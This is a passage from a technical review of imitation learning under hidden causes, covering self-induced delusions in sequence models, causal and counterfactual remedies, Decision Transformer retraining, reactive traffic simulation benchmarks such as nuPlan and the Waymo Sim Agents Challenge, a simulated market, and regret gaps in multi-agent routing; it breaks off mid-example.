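$$p(u\mid a,o)\;\propto\;p(u)\,\pi_D(a\mid u)\,p(o\mid u,a)$$

$$p(u\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;p(u)\,p(o\mid u,a)$$

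The first is correct when the demonstrator chose the action, and the second when the model chose it. They differ only in the factor $\pi_D(a\mid u)$, the probability that the demonstrator would have taken this action given the hidden cause.

Suppose a price keeps moving in one direction for many trades, and the trader judges that direction correctly 90 per cent of the time. A trade in the right direction makes a profit 80 per cent of the time, and a trade in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time. The model buys by chance and loses money. If it counts its purchase as evidence, the purchase multiplies the odds of a rising price by nine and the loss divides them by four. The probability of a rising price goes from 50 to 69 per cent, so the model will probably buy again. After three losing purchases, the probability reaches 92 per cent. If the model treats its purchases as interventions,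 only the losses count as evidence, and the probability falls to 20 per cent after one loss and 1.5 per cent after three.

Once the model has the right probabilities, it can draw a direction at random from them and act as the trader would if that direction were correct. This is called Thompson sampling, and under broad conditions it converges to the demonstrator's policy. *Shaking the foundations* tested both kinds of update on a choice among five slot-machine arms, with a demonstrator who picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, while the model that treated them as interventions found the best arm every time.

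The remedy requires knowing what causes what. If the model's orders were large enough to move the price, buying would cause a rise, and the model would be right to predict one after a purchase.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A network that predicts the next entry in a sequence has no separate symbol for do(*a*), so it has to learn the difference in training. *Shaking the foundations* proposes the following procedure:

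1. The training program draws a hidden cause at random and shows it to the demonstrator but not to the model.
2. The model predicts the demonstrator's action, then draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The demonstrator reveals what he or she would have done. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because nobody carries the action out.
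4. The environment responds to the model's action. The model's loss is −log of the probability it had given to this response, which is the factual signal.

In the trader's case, half of the model's random purchases lose money, so the factual signal teaches the model to assign probability ½ to a profit. With enough training and a flexible enough network, its predictions match those of the second update above.

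The procedure resembles DAgger, since the demonstrator comments on situations that the model has brought about. But DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the demonstrator, whereas cloning with a hidden cause stays biased regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model. This bias also differs from the error of the driving policy that copies its last action, which enough varied data could correct.

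Recordings alone cannot supply the counterfactual signal. If the model sells where the trader bought, the rest of the recording still shows what happened after a purchase. Switching to a recording that begins with a sale doesn't help, because the price was about to fall when the trader made that sale. *Shaking the foundations* concludes that learning offline requires assumptions about the hidden cause, but leaves open how to build them in.

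The problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden cause. If the record included the trader's private data, a purchase would add nothing to what the model could infer about the price, and the two updates would be the same. *RAIL* (2026), which studies students that see less than their teachers, gives a related condition. For the student to copy without loss, the teacher's action must be independent of whatever else the teacher sees, given what the student sees.

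Without that condition, treating actions as interventions removes the false confidence but does not supply the missing information. In the original example, the model would still profit on only half of its trades, though it would now predict this correctly.

### Contexts that reveal themselves

Sometimes the results of a model's own actions reveal the hidden cause. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden context stays fixed for a whole episode, like the direction of the price that keeps moving one way. If the direction instead changed at random before every trade, past results would not help the model predict the next one.

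Swamy and colleagues compare offline learners with on-policy learners, which train on the histories they produce themselves, with or without queries to the demonstrator. Suppose that an on-policy learner's error at each step eventually settles at $e'_\infty$, and that repairing any mistake adds at most *u* to its total loss. They prove that its average loss per step over a very long episode is at most $u\,e'_\infty$. If the learner can eventually identify the context and act on it, this bound is zero, so its early mistakes don't affect the long-run average.

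For an offline learner, the bound adds up the errors from every step, so early mistakes still count at the end. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss is about as large as the bound, even though the learner's error on the demonstrator's histories falls to zero. In those histories the early actions came from someone who knew the context, so repeating them was usually right.

Swamy and colleagues first tested this on a five-armed slot machine similar to the one above, where the learner receives a noisy signal of whether it chose the right arm. Both learners computed exact probabilities and differed only in whether they counted their own actions as evidence. After 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner did as well as the demonstrator wherever the signal carried any information. The offline learner succeeded in some settings and failed in others, and a slight change in the noise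 or in the demonstrator's error rate could change the outcome. Where it failed, it repeated its random first choice indefinitely, which they call latching, and was right in only a fifth of episodes.

The offline learner succeeded more often when the demonstrator made more mistakes. The trading example shows why. If the trader were right only 70 per cent of the time, a purchase would multiply the odds of a rising price by 2.3 instead of nine, and a single loss would outweigh that evidence.

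They then trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator could see from the start. One robot could observe whether it was above or below the target, and the other could observe the target after 200 steps. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average, although those steps contained useful clues. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply in this way, and it eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with history than without. The robot experiments used only four training runs per method, but their results agree with the theory.

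Interaction helps less when it cannot reveal what the teacher knows. In on-policy self-distillation, one language model acts as both student and teacher, but the teacher also reads a worked solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model at points where the student's reasoning had gone wrong. From there, the teacher reached the correct answer 77 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent. When the teacher read an unrelated solution instead, it succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, so its advantage came from the solution's content. Under one common training loss, the student can at best match the teacher's average prediction over all the solutions that might apply.

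That average can be a poor guide to reasoning. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, reports that a teacher that already has the answer stops hesitating, and the student learns to skip reasoning it needs. The review reports relative losses of up to 17 per cent, but attributes them to the kind of information the teacher receives, not to self-distillation itself.

### Using a causal diagram or a noisy measurement

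Other work tries to handle hidden causes by making explicit assumptions about them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates causes that the demonstrator can see from causes that nobody sees. The trader's private data are of the first kind. A fault that alters the trader's orders and also affects the price would be of the second kind, and would add correlations to the record that the trader never intended. The thesis bounds the imitator's loss, taking both kinds into account.

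One possible assumption is a causal diagram, a graph of which variables affect which others. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses such a diagram to determine whether imitation is possible when the demonstrator and the imitator observe different things, as when a driver reacts to car horns that a video recording leaves out. If imitation is possible, the algorithm also finds a suitable policy for each action.

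*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended this approach to tasks with a thousand steps or more. In its main test, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in a wind that it cannot sense. The demonstrator sees which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading helps predict the demonstrator's turns. When the wind changes, the reading becomes misleading, and an imitator that relies on it walks into walls. The causal methods use the diagram to identify which inputs are safe, and they leave out the compass.

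All four standard methods that used the compass succeeded 0 per cent of the time in both of the robot's mazes. In the medium maze, causal cloning succeeded 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for the demonstrator. In the large maze, the rates were 39.8 and 55.9 per cent. Causal cloning did worse than the demonstrator there because small errors compounded and the robot drifted off the recorded path. The best causal methods also trained by acting in the maze, and succeeded 90.7 per cent of the time in the medium maze and 58.9 per cent in the large one.

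When the wind stayed as it was in the recordings, the standard methods did about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. Because the wind changes independently of the robot, these results show how hidden causes make policies fragile but do not test for auto-suggestive delusions. The causal methods also require the right diagram.

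Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, use a noisy measurement of the hidden cause instead, and need neither queries nor practice. Suppose a doctor can tell which patients are severely ill, which is 30 per cent of all patients, and steps up treatment for those patients only. The record does not show severity, but it does include a blood test that is sometimes wrong. Among patients with the same vital signs today, the figures depend on how their signs looked earlier:

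| Patients | Blood test high (%) | Doctor steps up treatment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same signs today, good signs earlier | 44 | 40 |
| Same signs today, poor signs earlier | 74 | 90 |
| All patients | 38 | to be estimated |

The method uses weights that combine the two groups' blood test figures into the figure for all patients. Weights of 1.2 and −0.2 do this, since 1.2 × 44 − 0.2 × 74 = 38. Applying the same weights to the doctor's decisions gives 1.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 90 = 30 per cent. This is how often the doctor would step up treatment if every patient had today's signs but kept their own severity. It equals the true share of severely ill patients, although the record does not include severity.

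The imitator then takes whichever action is most common under this calculation, so it would not step up treatment here. But if the two groups are the same size, the doctor stepped up treatment for 65 per cent of the patients with these signs. The method is designed to ignore what the signs reveal about severity, which protects the imitator if it moves to a hospital where that link is different but makes it less accurate where the link still holds. Bo and Ghassami accept that ordinary cloning is often sensible when conditions stay the same. They tested their method on real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, and it made fewer errors than cloning when the mix of patients or the quality of the measurements changed.

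### Expecting to play badly later

A predictive model can also go wrong when the record hides nothing about the environment. Suppose developers train a model on games by players of all skill levels and want it to play better than average. They can put the result at the start of each recorded game, then ask the model for the moves of a player who won. The Decision Transformer, a network trained on sequences of moves and rewards, works this way.

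Douglas and colleagues show that such a model chooses each move as though an average player would make the later ones. They call this predictor-policy incoherence. It resembles an auto-suggestive delusion, except that the hidden cause is the player's own skill. An opening that needs several good follow-up moves usually fails in the record, so the model avoids it, even if it would play those moves itself.

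In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability ½, whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The best first card is therefore a diamond.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. Out of eight games, on average, one has three diamonds and wins. Four begin with a heart, and two of those win. Only a third of the winners began with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning begins with a diamond with probability 1/3. But every winner who began with a diamond chose two more, so if the model began with a diamond, it would do the same and be certain to win.

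The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins, and train it on those. Each round changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,P_k(\text{win}\mid s,a)$$

Here $P_k(\text{win}\mid s,a)$ is the chance of winning if the current policy makes all the later moves. Out of 300 games, the model begins 100 with a diamond and wins them all. It begins the other 200 with a heart and wins 100 of them. Half of the winning games begin with a diamond, and from then on the odds of choosing a diamond double in every round.

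| Policy | First card is a diamond | Wins after a first diamond | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |

Conditioning on winning makes the first choice worse but still improves the overall result, because the later cards improve so much.

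### Convergence and experiments

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy. The theorem covers games with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, where the player either wins or loses at the end. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every state, since the model cannot learn from winning moves it never plays. The theorem also assumes the model fits its data perfectly.

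The proof works backwards from the last move. After *k* rounds, the probability of an action at the last move is proportional to its original probability times the *k*th power of its chance of winning. If two actions are equally likely at first and win with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the better one is about ten times as likely as the other after 20 rounds. Once the last move is nearly optimal, the same argument applies to the move before it.

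In a follow-up, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) distinguish coherence from optimality. They call a policy coherent if its choices reflect how well it would play later, even if it doesn't always choose the best action. Suppose a runner can take a safe forest path that wins with probability ¾, or a ridge path that wins for certain if the runner makes the right turn later. If the runner would otherwise turn at random, the ridge wins only half the time, and a model conditioned on winning takes it with probability 0.4. A coherent policy that chooses paths in proportion to their chances of winning takes the ridge with probability 4/7, or about 0.57, while an optimal policy always takes it. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining reduces incoherence, as they define it, and increases expected reward.

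Douglas and colleagues tested the retraining on noughts and crosses, using a small Decision Transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games. A win scored 1 and a draw ½, and the opponent played at random. Going first, the model scored 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, the conditioned model scored 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, which is consistent with their theorem because they proved only that it falls to zero in the limit.

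One test of auto-suggestive delusions used a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed. The demonstrators knew the whole code, so in the recorded games the padlock opened as soon as they had set the last switches. A small transformer trained on these games therefore predicted success after setting those switches itself, although it could only guess the last five digits. Retraining it on its own games, with the failures labelled, cut the measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, so in this test the retraining mostly corrected the model's predictions.

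Training on the failures is essential for removing delusions. If the stock-trading model trained only on its profitable trades, every purchase in its data would again come before a profit, and its false confidence would return. In the card game, however, the losing games should be left out, because training only on the winning games improves the model's first choice.

This selection makes the method more than imitation, because someone has to record who won, and that record serves as a reward. The retrained model ends up winning almost every card game, while the random players it first learned from won three in eight. Retraining on everything a model produces, without selecting by outcome, does not tend to improve play.

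## Simulated traffic in which the other drivers react

In the earlier driving examples, other road users behaved as they had in the recordings. That assumption fails once the imitator does something the recorded driver did not, because the driver behind may brake, swerve or speed up in response. A developer testing a policy in simulation therefore has to supply σ, the rule that gives the other drivers' actions. The simulator can replay the recorded cars, use drivers trained by imitation, or treat the drivers as players in a game and compute their behaviour.

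### One merge, several verdicts

Suppose a recording shows a person joining a motorway behind a van. The imitator instead pulls in 12 metres ahead of the van. The imitator is travelling 5 metres per second slower than the van and speeds up by 1 metre per second every second.

If the simulator replays the van's recorded path, the van keeps its speed and hits the car after four seconds. A real driver would probably ease off, and slowing by just 1 metre per second every second would keep the gap above 5.75 metres. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed traffic makes real drivers look much too aggressive, because a replayed car never leaves its path.

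Many simulators use a simple rule instead, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It sets a car's acceleration to

$$a\;-\;a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}\;-\;a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

where *v* is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed its driver wants, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap the driver wants. The constants *a* and δ set how briskly the car accelerates. The van ignores the imitator until it is in the van's lane. Then *s* is suddenly much smaller than *s*\*, the van brakes hard, and the merge succeeds. Montali and colleagues consider such drivers too accommodating.

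Suppose a model fitted to recordings predicts that the van will ease off 80 per cent of the time and hold its speed 20 per cent of the time. One merge in five would then end in a collision. But in *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) always choose the learned drivers' most probable move, to make the simulation repeatable. Under that rule, the van would ease off every time.

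In a game, each driver also takes account of what the others are likely to do. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, give each agent *j* a policy $\bar\pi_j$ for how it would act alone, and a cost ℓ for each pair of agents' actions. The agent minimises its expected costs plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departing from $\bar\pi_j$. If the others' policies stay fixed, its best policy is

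$$\pi_j(a)\;\propto\;\bar\pi_j(a)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_k}\,\ell(a,b)\Big)$$

Suppose that, acting alone, the van would hold its speed with probability 0.9 and a joining driver would cut in with probability 0.5. Cutting in ahead of a van that holds its speed carries a penalty of 4, and no other outcome is penalised. At the Nash equilibrium, where no driver would gain by changing policy alone, joining drivers cut in 3 per cent of the time and the van holds its speed 89 per cent of the time. An imitator that always cuts in would therefore usually crash. If the van's driver knew that the imitator always cuts in, the driver would hold speed only 14 per cent of the time.

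| Model of the van | Collisions per 100 merges |
|---|---|
| Replayed recording | 100 |
| IDM | 0 |
| Learned driver, moves drawn at random | 20 |
| Learned driver, most probable move only | 0 |
| Game, van expects an ordinary joining driver | 89 |
| Game, van knows the car will cut in | 14 |

### How the choice of traffic changes rankings

nuPlan, a benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, lets developers test the same planner in different kinds of traffic. A planner is the program that drives the test car. It scores up to 100 for progress, comfort and safe distances, but gets zero for a scene in which it causes a collision or leaves the road. The other vehicles either replay their recordings or follow IDM. Pedestrians and cyclists are always replayed because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

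Hagedorn and colleagues added learned traffic by training SMART, a model that predicts each vehicle's next movement, on nuPlan's recordings. The table shows six of the planners they compared on the standard set of scenes. They took the replay scores from earlier papers and ran the other tests themselves.

| Planner | Method | Replay | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |
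| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 93 | 87 | 84 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |

PlanTF beats the simple IDM planner by nine points in replayed traffic, ties with it in IDM traffic, and loses by five points in SMART traffic. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the top planner, attributes the imitators' difficulty with IDM traffic to their training, in which the other cars did not react. The CaRL planner trained by driving in the simulator.

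Two studies that used learned models to control traffic reached opposite conclusions on a harder set of scenes. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to control the vehicles that interacted most with the test car, while the rest followed their recorded paths.

| Planner | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic (Hagedorn) | IDM traffic (Peng) | Diffusion traffic (Peng) |
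|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Recorded human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two studies' IDM scores differ by at most a point, so the disagreement almost certainly comes from the learned traffic. The rule-based planner stays ahead in SMART traffic but falls behind both imitators in diffusion traffic. The last row may help explain this, because a recorded drive cannot adapt and so scores well only if the other cars stay close to what they did in reality. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, many of the other cars follow their recordings exactly, which may also help planners trained on such recordings.

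The effect of changing the traffic model also depends on traffic density. In lane-change tests by Hagedorn and colleagues, switching from IDM to SMART raised CaRL's score from 63 to 69 in light traffic but lowered it from 66 to 29 in dense traffic. Each density had only ten scenes, so these figures are rough.

Planners also do best in the kind of traffic they trained in. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested several planners on 1,000 scenes with heavy interaction. One planner, trained by self-play (reinforcement learning against copies of itself), scored 59 among those copies, 45 in IDM traffic and 37 in replayed traffic. SMART, used as a planner, scored 28 in IDM traffic but 38 in replayed traffic, one point above the self-play planner. Longer training did not help the self-play planner generalise. Over 100 billion steps of experience, its collision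 rate stayed near zero among its copies but was about ten times higher in IDM traffic.

### Scoring simulated drivers for realism

Much like a language model, SMART divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts each road user's next piece from the scene so far. Because it learns by behaviour cloning, its errors can compound, and each simulated driver's error also changes what the others see.

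The main public test of such models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving car company Waymo started in 2023. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 road users, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. Their models must have the form

$$p(\text{car},\text{others})=\prod_{t}\pi(\text{car}_t\mid h_t)\;q(\text{others}_t\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the scene up to that moment. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains that this separation would, in principle, let developers use the simulated traffic with new releases of the car's software. It also means that the other drivers can respond to where the car has been, but not to which policy is driving it.

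There is only one recorded future to compare with the 32 simulated ones. For each road user and each moment, the scoring program makes a histogram of the simulated values of some feature, such as speed, and looks up the probability $p_t$ of the recorded value. If 8 of the 32 simulated vans are in the same speed range as the recorded van, $p_t$ is 0.25. The feature's score is the geometric mean over time:

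$$m=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

The realism score is a weighted average over features of motion, interaction and road use, including collisions and, since 2025, red-light violations. Even a perfect model scores below 1. For example, if real drivers are equally likely to choose any of four speed ranges, no model can score above 0.25 on speed. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests with the 2024 version of the score, the recorded traffic scored 0.80, SMART 0.74 and IDM 0.67.

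This is a weak test of how drivers react. A van that brakes at random in half of the runs can have the same speed histogram as a van that brakes only when a car cuts in. Features such as the distance to the nearest object may reveal the difference, but only indirectly. Entrants also simulate the test car, which likewise scores well by driving as the recorded car did, so the other drivers never have to respond to an unfamiliar policy. The official score also covers only selected road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) recommends also checking all moving road users to see whether the whole scene stays safe.

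### Training drivers on their own mistakes

DAgger could reduce compounding errors, but it would need people to say what they would do in millions of simulated situations. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, take the corrections from existing recordings instead. Their method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), works as follows:

1. Train a traffic model by ordinary cloning.
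2. Place every road user at its recorded starting position.
3. At each step, list the *K* movements that the model considers most likely for each road user. Carry out the one that ends closest to that road user's next recorded position.
4. From the position that the road user has actually reached, search the model's whole vocabulary of 2,048 movements for the one that leads closest to the next recorded position. Store this movement as the correct answer.
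5. Train the model to predict the stored answers, and repeat with new scenes.

If $s_t$ is the simulated position, $\hat s_{t+1}$ the next recorded one and $f(s_t,c)$ the result of movement *c*, the movement carried out and the correct answer are

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top }K}d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big),\qquad \hat c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{all}}d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

With *K* = 1, the simulation follows the model's own first choice, and with *K* = 2,048 it follows the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows, which amounts to cloning. Choosing a value in between matters because a recording can correct only small deviations. If the recorded van turned left and the simulated one has gone straight, steering back towards the recorded path makes no sense.

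On the 2024 leaderboard, CAT-K with *K* = 32 raised the realism score of a 7-million-parameter SMART model from 0.7591 to 0.7702, above the 0.7614 of a 102-million-parameter version. The small model reached 0.7671 with careful tuning and no CAT-K, so CAT-K accounts for perhaps 0.003 of the gain. In a separate comparison on 880 scenes, cloning scored 0.7581 and CAT-K scored 0.7616, but choosing freely among the five most likely movements during training lowered the score to 0.6478.

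Zhang and colleagues also trained a planner for a single car with *K* = 3. Its collision rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 per cent, and its off-road rate from 0.53 to 0.35 per cent. The off-road improvement amounts to about two of the 880 scenes. CAT-K is designed to keep the simulated traffic near the recordings, so the simulated drivers learn to correct small errors but get little practice with a car that does something new.

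The leading published results of 2026 are almost tied. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a realism score of 0.7865 for a model trained only by imitation, and lists *RLFTSim* at 0.7857. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists another model, SMART-R1, at 0.7855. These scores can't be compared with those from 2024 because Waymo has changed the metric. Waymo held no formal contest in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page.

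*RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism metric to build a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes a high score less useful as an independent check. Even without such training, a high score does not guarantee good driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K scored higher for realism than self-play drivers trained with a little human data (0.755 versus 0.725), but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks.

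### Learning the costs of a game

In the merge example, the cost of 4 was given. Sun and Murphey estimate such costs from demonstrations, which makes the problem an inverse game. They first train a policy to predict each agent's actions from its own state alone, which gives the habits $\bar\pi_j$.

A neural network represents the cost ℓ for any pair of agents. For a given network, an iterative algorithm finds the equilibrium, and the training program computes how probable the demonstrated actions are under the equilibrium policies. Because the equilibrium changes smoothly with the network's parameters, the program can compute how to adjust the parameters to make those actions more probable. The network only has to learn how agents affect one another, since the habits already cover where each agent wants to go.

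Sun and Murphey tested this on five simulated agents that cross a shared space without colliding. They trained a policy on 50 demonstrations, then let it control one agent in 100 new trials. It stayed farther from the other agents than the policy that ignored them did, was no less efficient, and performed about as well as the program that had produced the demonstrations.

That program was a game solver, so the demonstrators were playing something close to an equilibrium. Human drivers may not do so, and the experiment does not test whether they do. The other agents in the trials also assumed that the learned agent was the same kind of agent as they were, with a particular set of costs. The van's driver made the same assumption in the version of the merge that ended in 89 collisions.

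### When people know that the car is automated

The main objection to all these models is that people may treat an unfamiliar automated car differently from a human driver. They may hang back because they don't trust it, or cut in front because they expect it to stop. A model fitted to human traffic gives σ(*b* | *h*), the probability of a response *b* after a history *h*. But the response may also depend on what people believe about the car, and more recordings of people driving among people would not show how.

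None of these studies compares simulated reactions with how people treat automated cars on real roads, so the evidence is indirect. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, SMART scored 37 as a planner among SMART drivers but only 10 among very cautious ones. They suggest SMART had learned a poor model of how drivers yield. This result concerns software, but it shows that skills learned among one population of drivers may not carry over to another.

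One reply is that Waymo's recordings come from its own vehicles, so the people in them were already sharing the road with one. This helps if the new software drives much like the old and people's attitudes have not changed. The reply applies less to nuPlan, whose recordings show expert human driving.

Developers can also test a policy against a range of drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a single network that can be set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. Their best planner, which combines rules with self-play, scored between 39 and 74 on the difficult scenes, depending on the traffic. This range shows how much the score depends on assumptions about other drivers, although real drivers could still respond in ways the tests don't cover.

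A policy could instead adapt once people's behaviour becomes clear. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, describe the other agent's behaviour by a parameter κ, such as a driver's aggressiveness. They estimate how the best policy parameters θ change with κ, and use the approximation

$$\theta^*(\kappa_{\text{new}})\approx\theta^*(\kappa_{\text{old}})+\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\kappa}\,(\kappa_{\text{new}}-\kappa_{\text{old}})$$

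In a simulated pursuit game, this method gave a better starting point than reusing the old policy. It requires a small change whose size the learner knows or can identify. It also treats κ as given, so it does not cover lasting changes that automated cars cause in how people drive.

The reversal on nuPlan's hard scenes shows that how policies rank depends on the traffic model, so a simulator whose drivers are not quite right may rank them incorrectly. A more direct test of the model would record how people respond to the same manoeuvre by automated and ordinary cars, then check whether the model predicts both responses.

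### The same construction in a financial market

Replaying historical prices to test a trading program has the same fault as replaying recorded cars: a large purchase would have raised the price, but the recorded prices can't react. Zhang and Yu, in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents*, built a market of imitators instead. They took prices from 2019 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, divided them into rising, falling and mixed periods, and trained ten trading policies on different periods. The policies learned from trades that a program generated with hindsight, buying before large rises and selling before large falls.

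Another network combines the ten policies' orders into a price change and learns to reproduce historical prices. Zhang and Yu then trained a new trader in this market by reinforcement learning, with its orders added to the others. They tested it on 12 periods it had not seen:

| Trader | Average return (%) | Average largest fall in value (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the simulated market | 1.98 | 4.97 | 0.00077 |
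| Buy and hold | 0.96 | 9.11 | −0.00063 |
| Imitation only | −0.64 | 2.98 | 0.00438 |

The new trader lost less than buy-and-hold in falling markets (6.6 against 14.2 per cent) and gained less in rising ones (12.2 against 18.6 per cent). Zhang and Yu claim it has the best risk-adjusted returns, but the imitation-only trader has a higher Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk.

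The tests also used historical prices, which did not respond to the trader's orders. Such tests can show that training in the simulated market produced a more cautious trader, but not that the simulator predicts how a real market would react to the trader's orders.

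## A route-planning app whose users can ignore it

The simulated drivers in the last section reacted to a car on the road. A route-planning app only gives advice, and each driver decides whether to take it. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Swamy and colleagues use such an app as their running example. A developer has records of the routes that an earlier version (the demonstrator) recommended, and trains a new version (the imitator) to make the same recommendations. The developer uses these records because they don't know what each driver wants.

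The state describes all the cars on the road, and an action is a set of recommendations, one per driver. Each driver sees only their own. If everyone obeys, the app controls all the cars, and copying it is an ordinary imitation problem with a very large action. The difficulty comes from drivers who leave the recommended route because they expect to do better on another.

### The value gap and the regret gap

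Let $V_i(\pi)$ be driver *i*'s expected total reward when app π gives the advice and everyone follows it. The value gap is the largest loss that any driver suffers from the change of version:

$$\max_i\big[V_i(\pi_D)-V_i(\pi_I)\big]$$

A departure φ is a rule that tells a driver what to do in each state, given the app's recommendation there. Let $V_i(\pi,\varphi)$ be driver *i*'s reward when that driver uses φ and everyone else obeys. An app's regret is the most that any driver could gain by departing from its advice:

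$$R(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\varphi}\big[V_i(\pi,\varphi)-V_i(\pi)\big]$$

The regret gap is $R(\pi_I)-R(\pi_D)$, the imitator's regret minus the old version's. If an app's regret is zero, no driver has a reason to ignore it, and its advice is a correlated equilibrium. If the regret gap is small, drivers have little more reason to ignore the imitator than they had to ignore the old version.

Suppose Ana's recommended route to work takes 30 minutes under both versions. With the old app, turning onto a side road would have saved her only 2 minutes, because the app would have kept sending other cars down that road. The new app responds to her turn by sending those cars elsewhere, so she saves 10 minutes. If no other driver can gain more, these savings are the two apps' regrets, and the regret gap is 8 minutes. The value gap is zero if the other drivers' journeys are also unchanged.

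Tang and colleagues split a driver's gain from departing into three differences:

$$V_i(\pi_I,\varphi)-V_i(\pi_I)=\underbrace{V_i(\pi_I,\varphi)-V_i(\pi_D,\varphi)}_{\text{same departure, different app}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi_D,\varphi)-V_i(\pi_D)}_{\text{gain under the old app}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi_D)-V_i(\pi_I)}_{\text{loss when all obey}}$$

Ana gains 10 minutes by ignoring the new app, which is the sum of 8, 2 and 0 minutes. The 0 is the loss when everyone obeys, which ordinary imitation learning reduces. The 2 is her gain from ignoring the old app, which training the new one can't change. The other 8 minutes depend on how the two apps respond after Ana turns off the recommended route. If nobody turned off the route in the recordings, the recordings contain no evidence about this.

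The problem arises only when there are at least two drivers. With one driver, the best possible journey is the same whichever app gives the advice, so its value cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other, and the regret gap equals the value gap.

An imitator can have a low regret gap without being good. Suppose two drivers get 2 each if both take the hill road, 1 each if both take the coast road, and nothing if they split up. Advice to take the coast road has no regret, because a driver who ignores it while the other follows it gets nothing. An app that replaces "hill" with "coast" therefore has a regret gap of zero, but each driver gets 1 less. Tang and colleagues prove that if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and every possible departure from the advice, the two apps must produce every state and action equally often, so this loss cannot occur.

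### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

An imitator can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly and still have a large regret gap. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which such an imitator's gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. As a routing problem, the game has two drivers, A and B, who share the same reward and can each take road 1, 2 or 3 at each junction.

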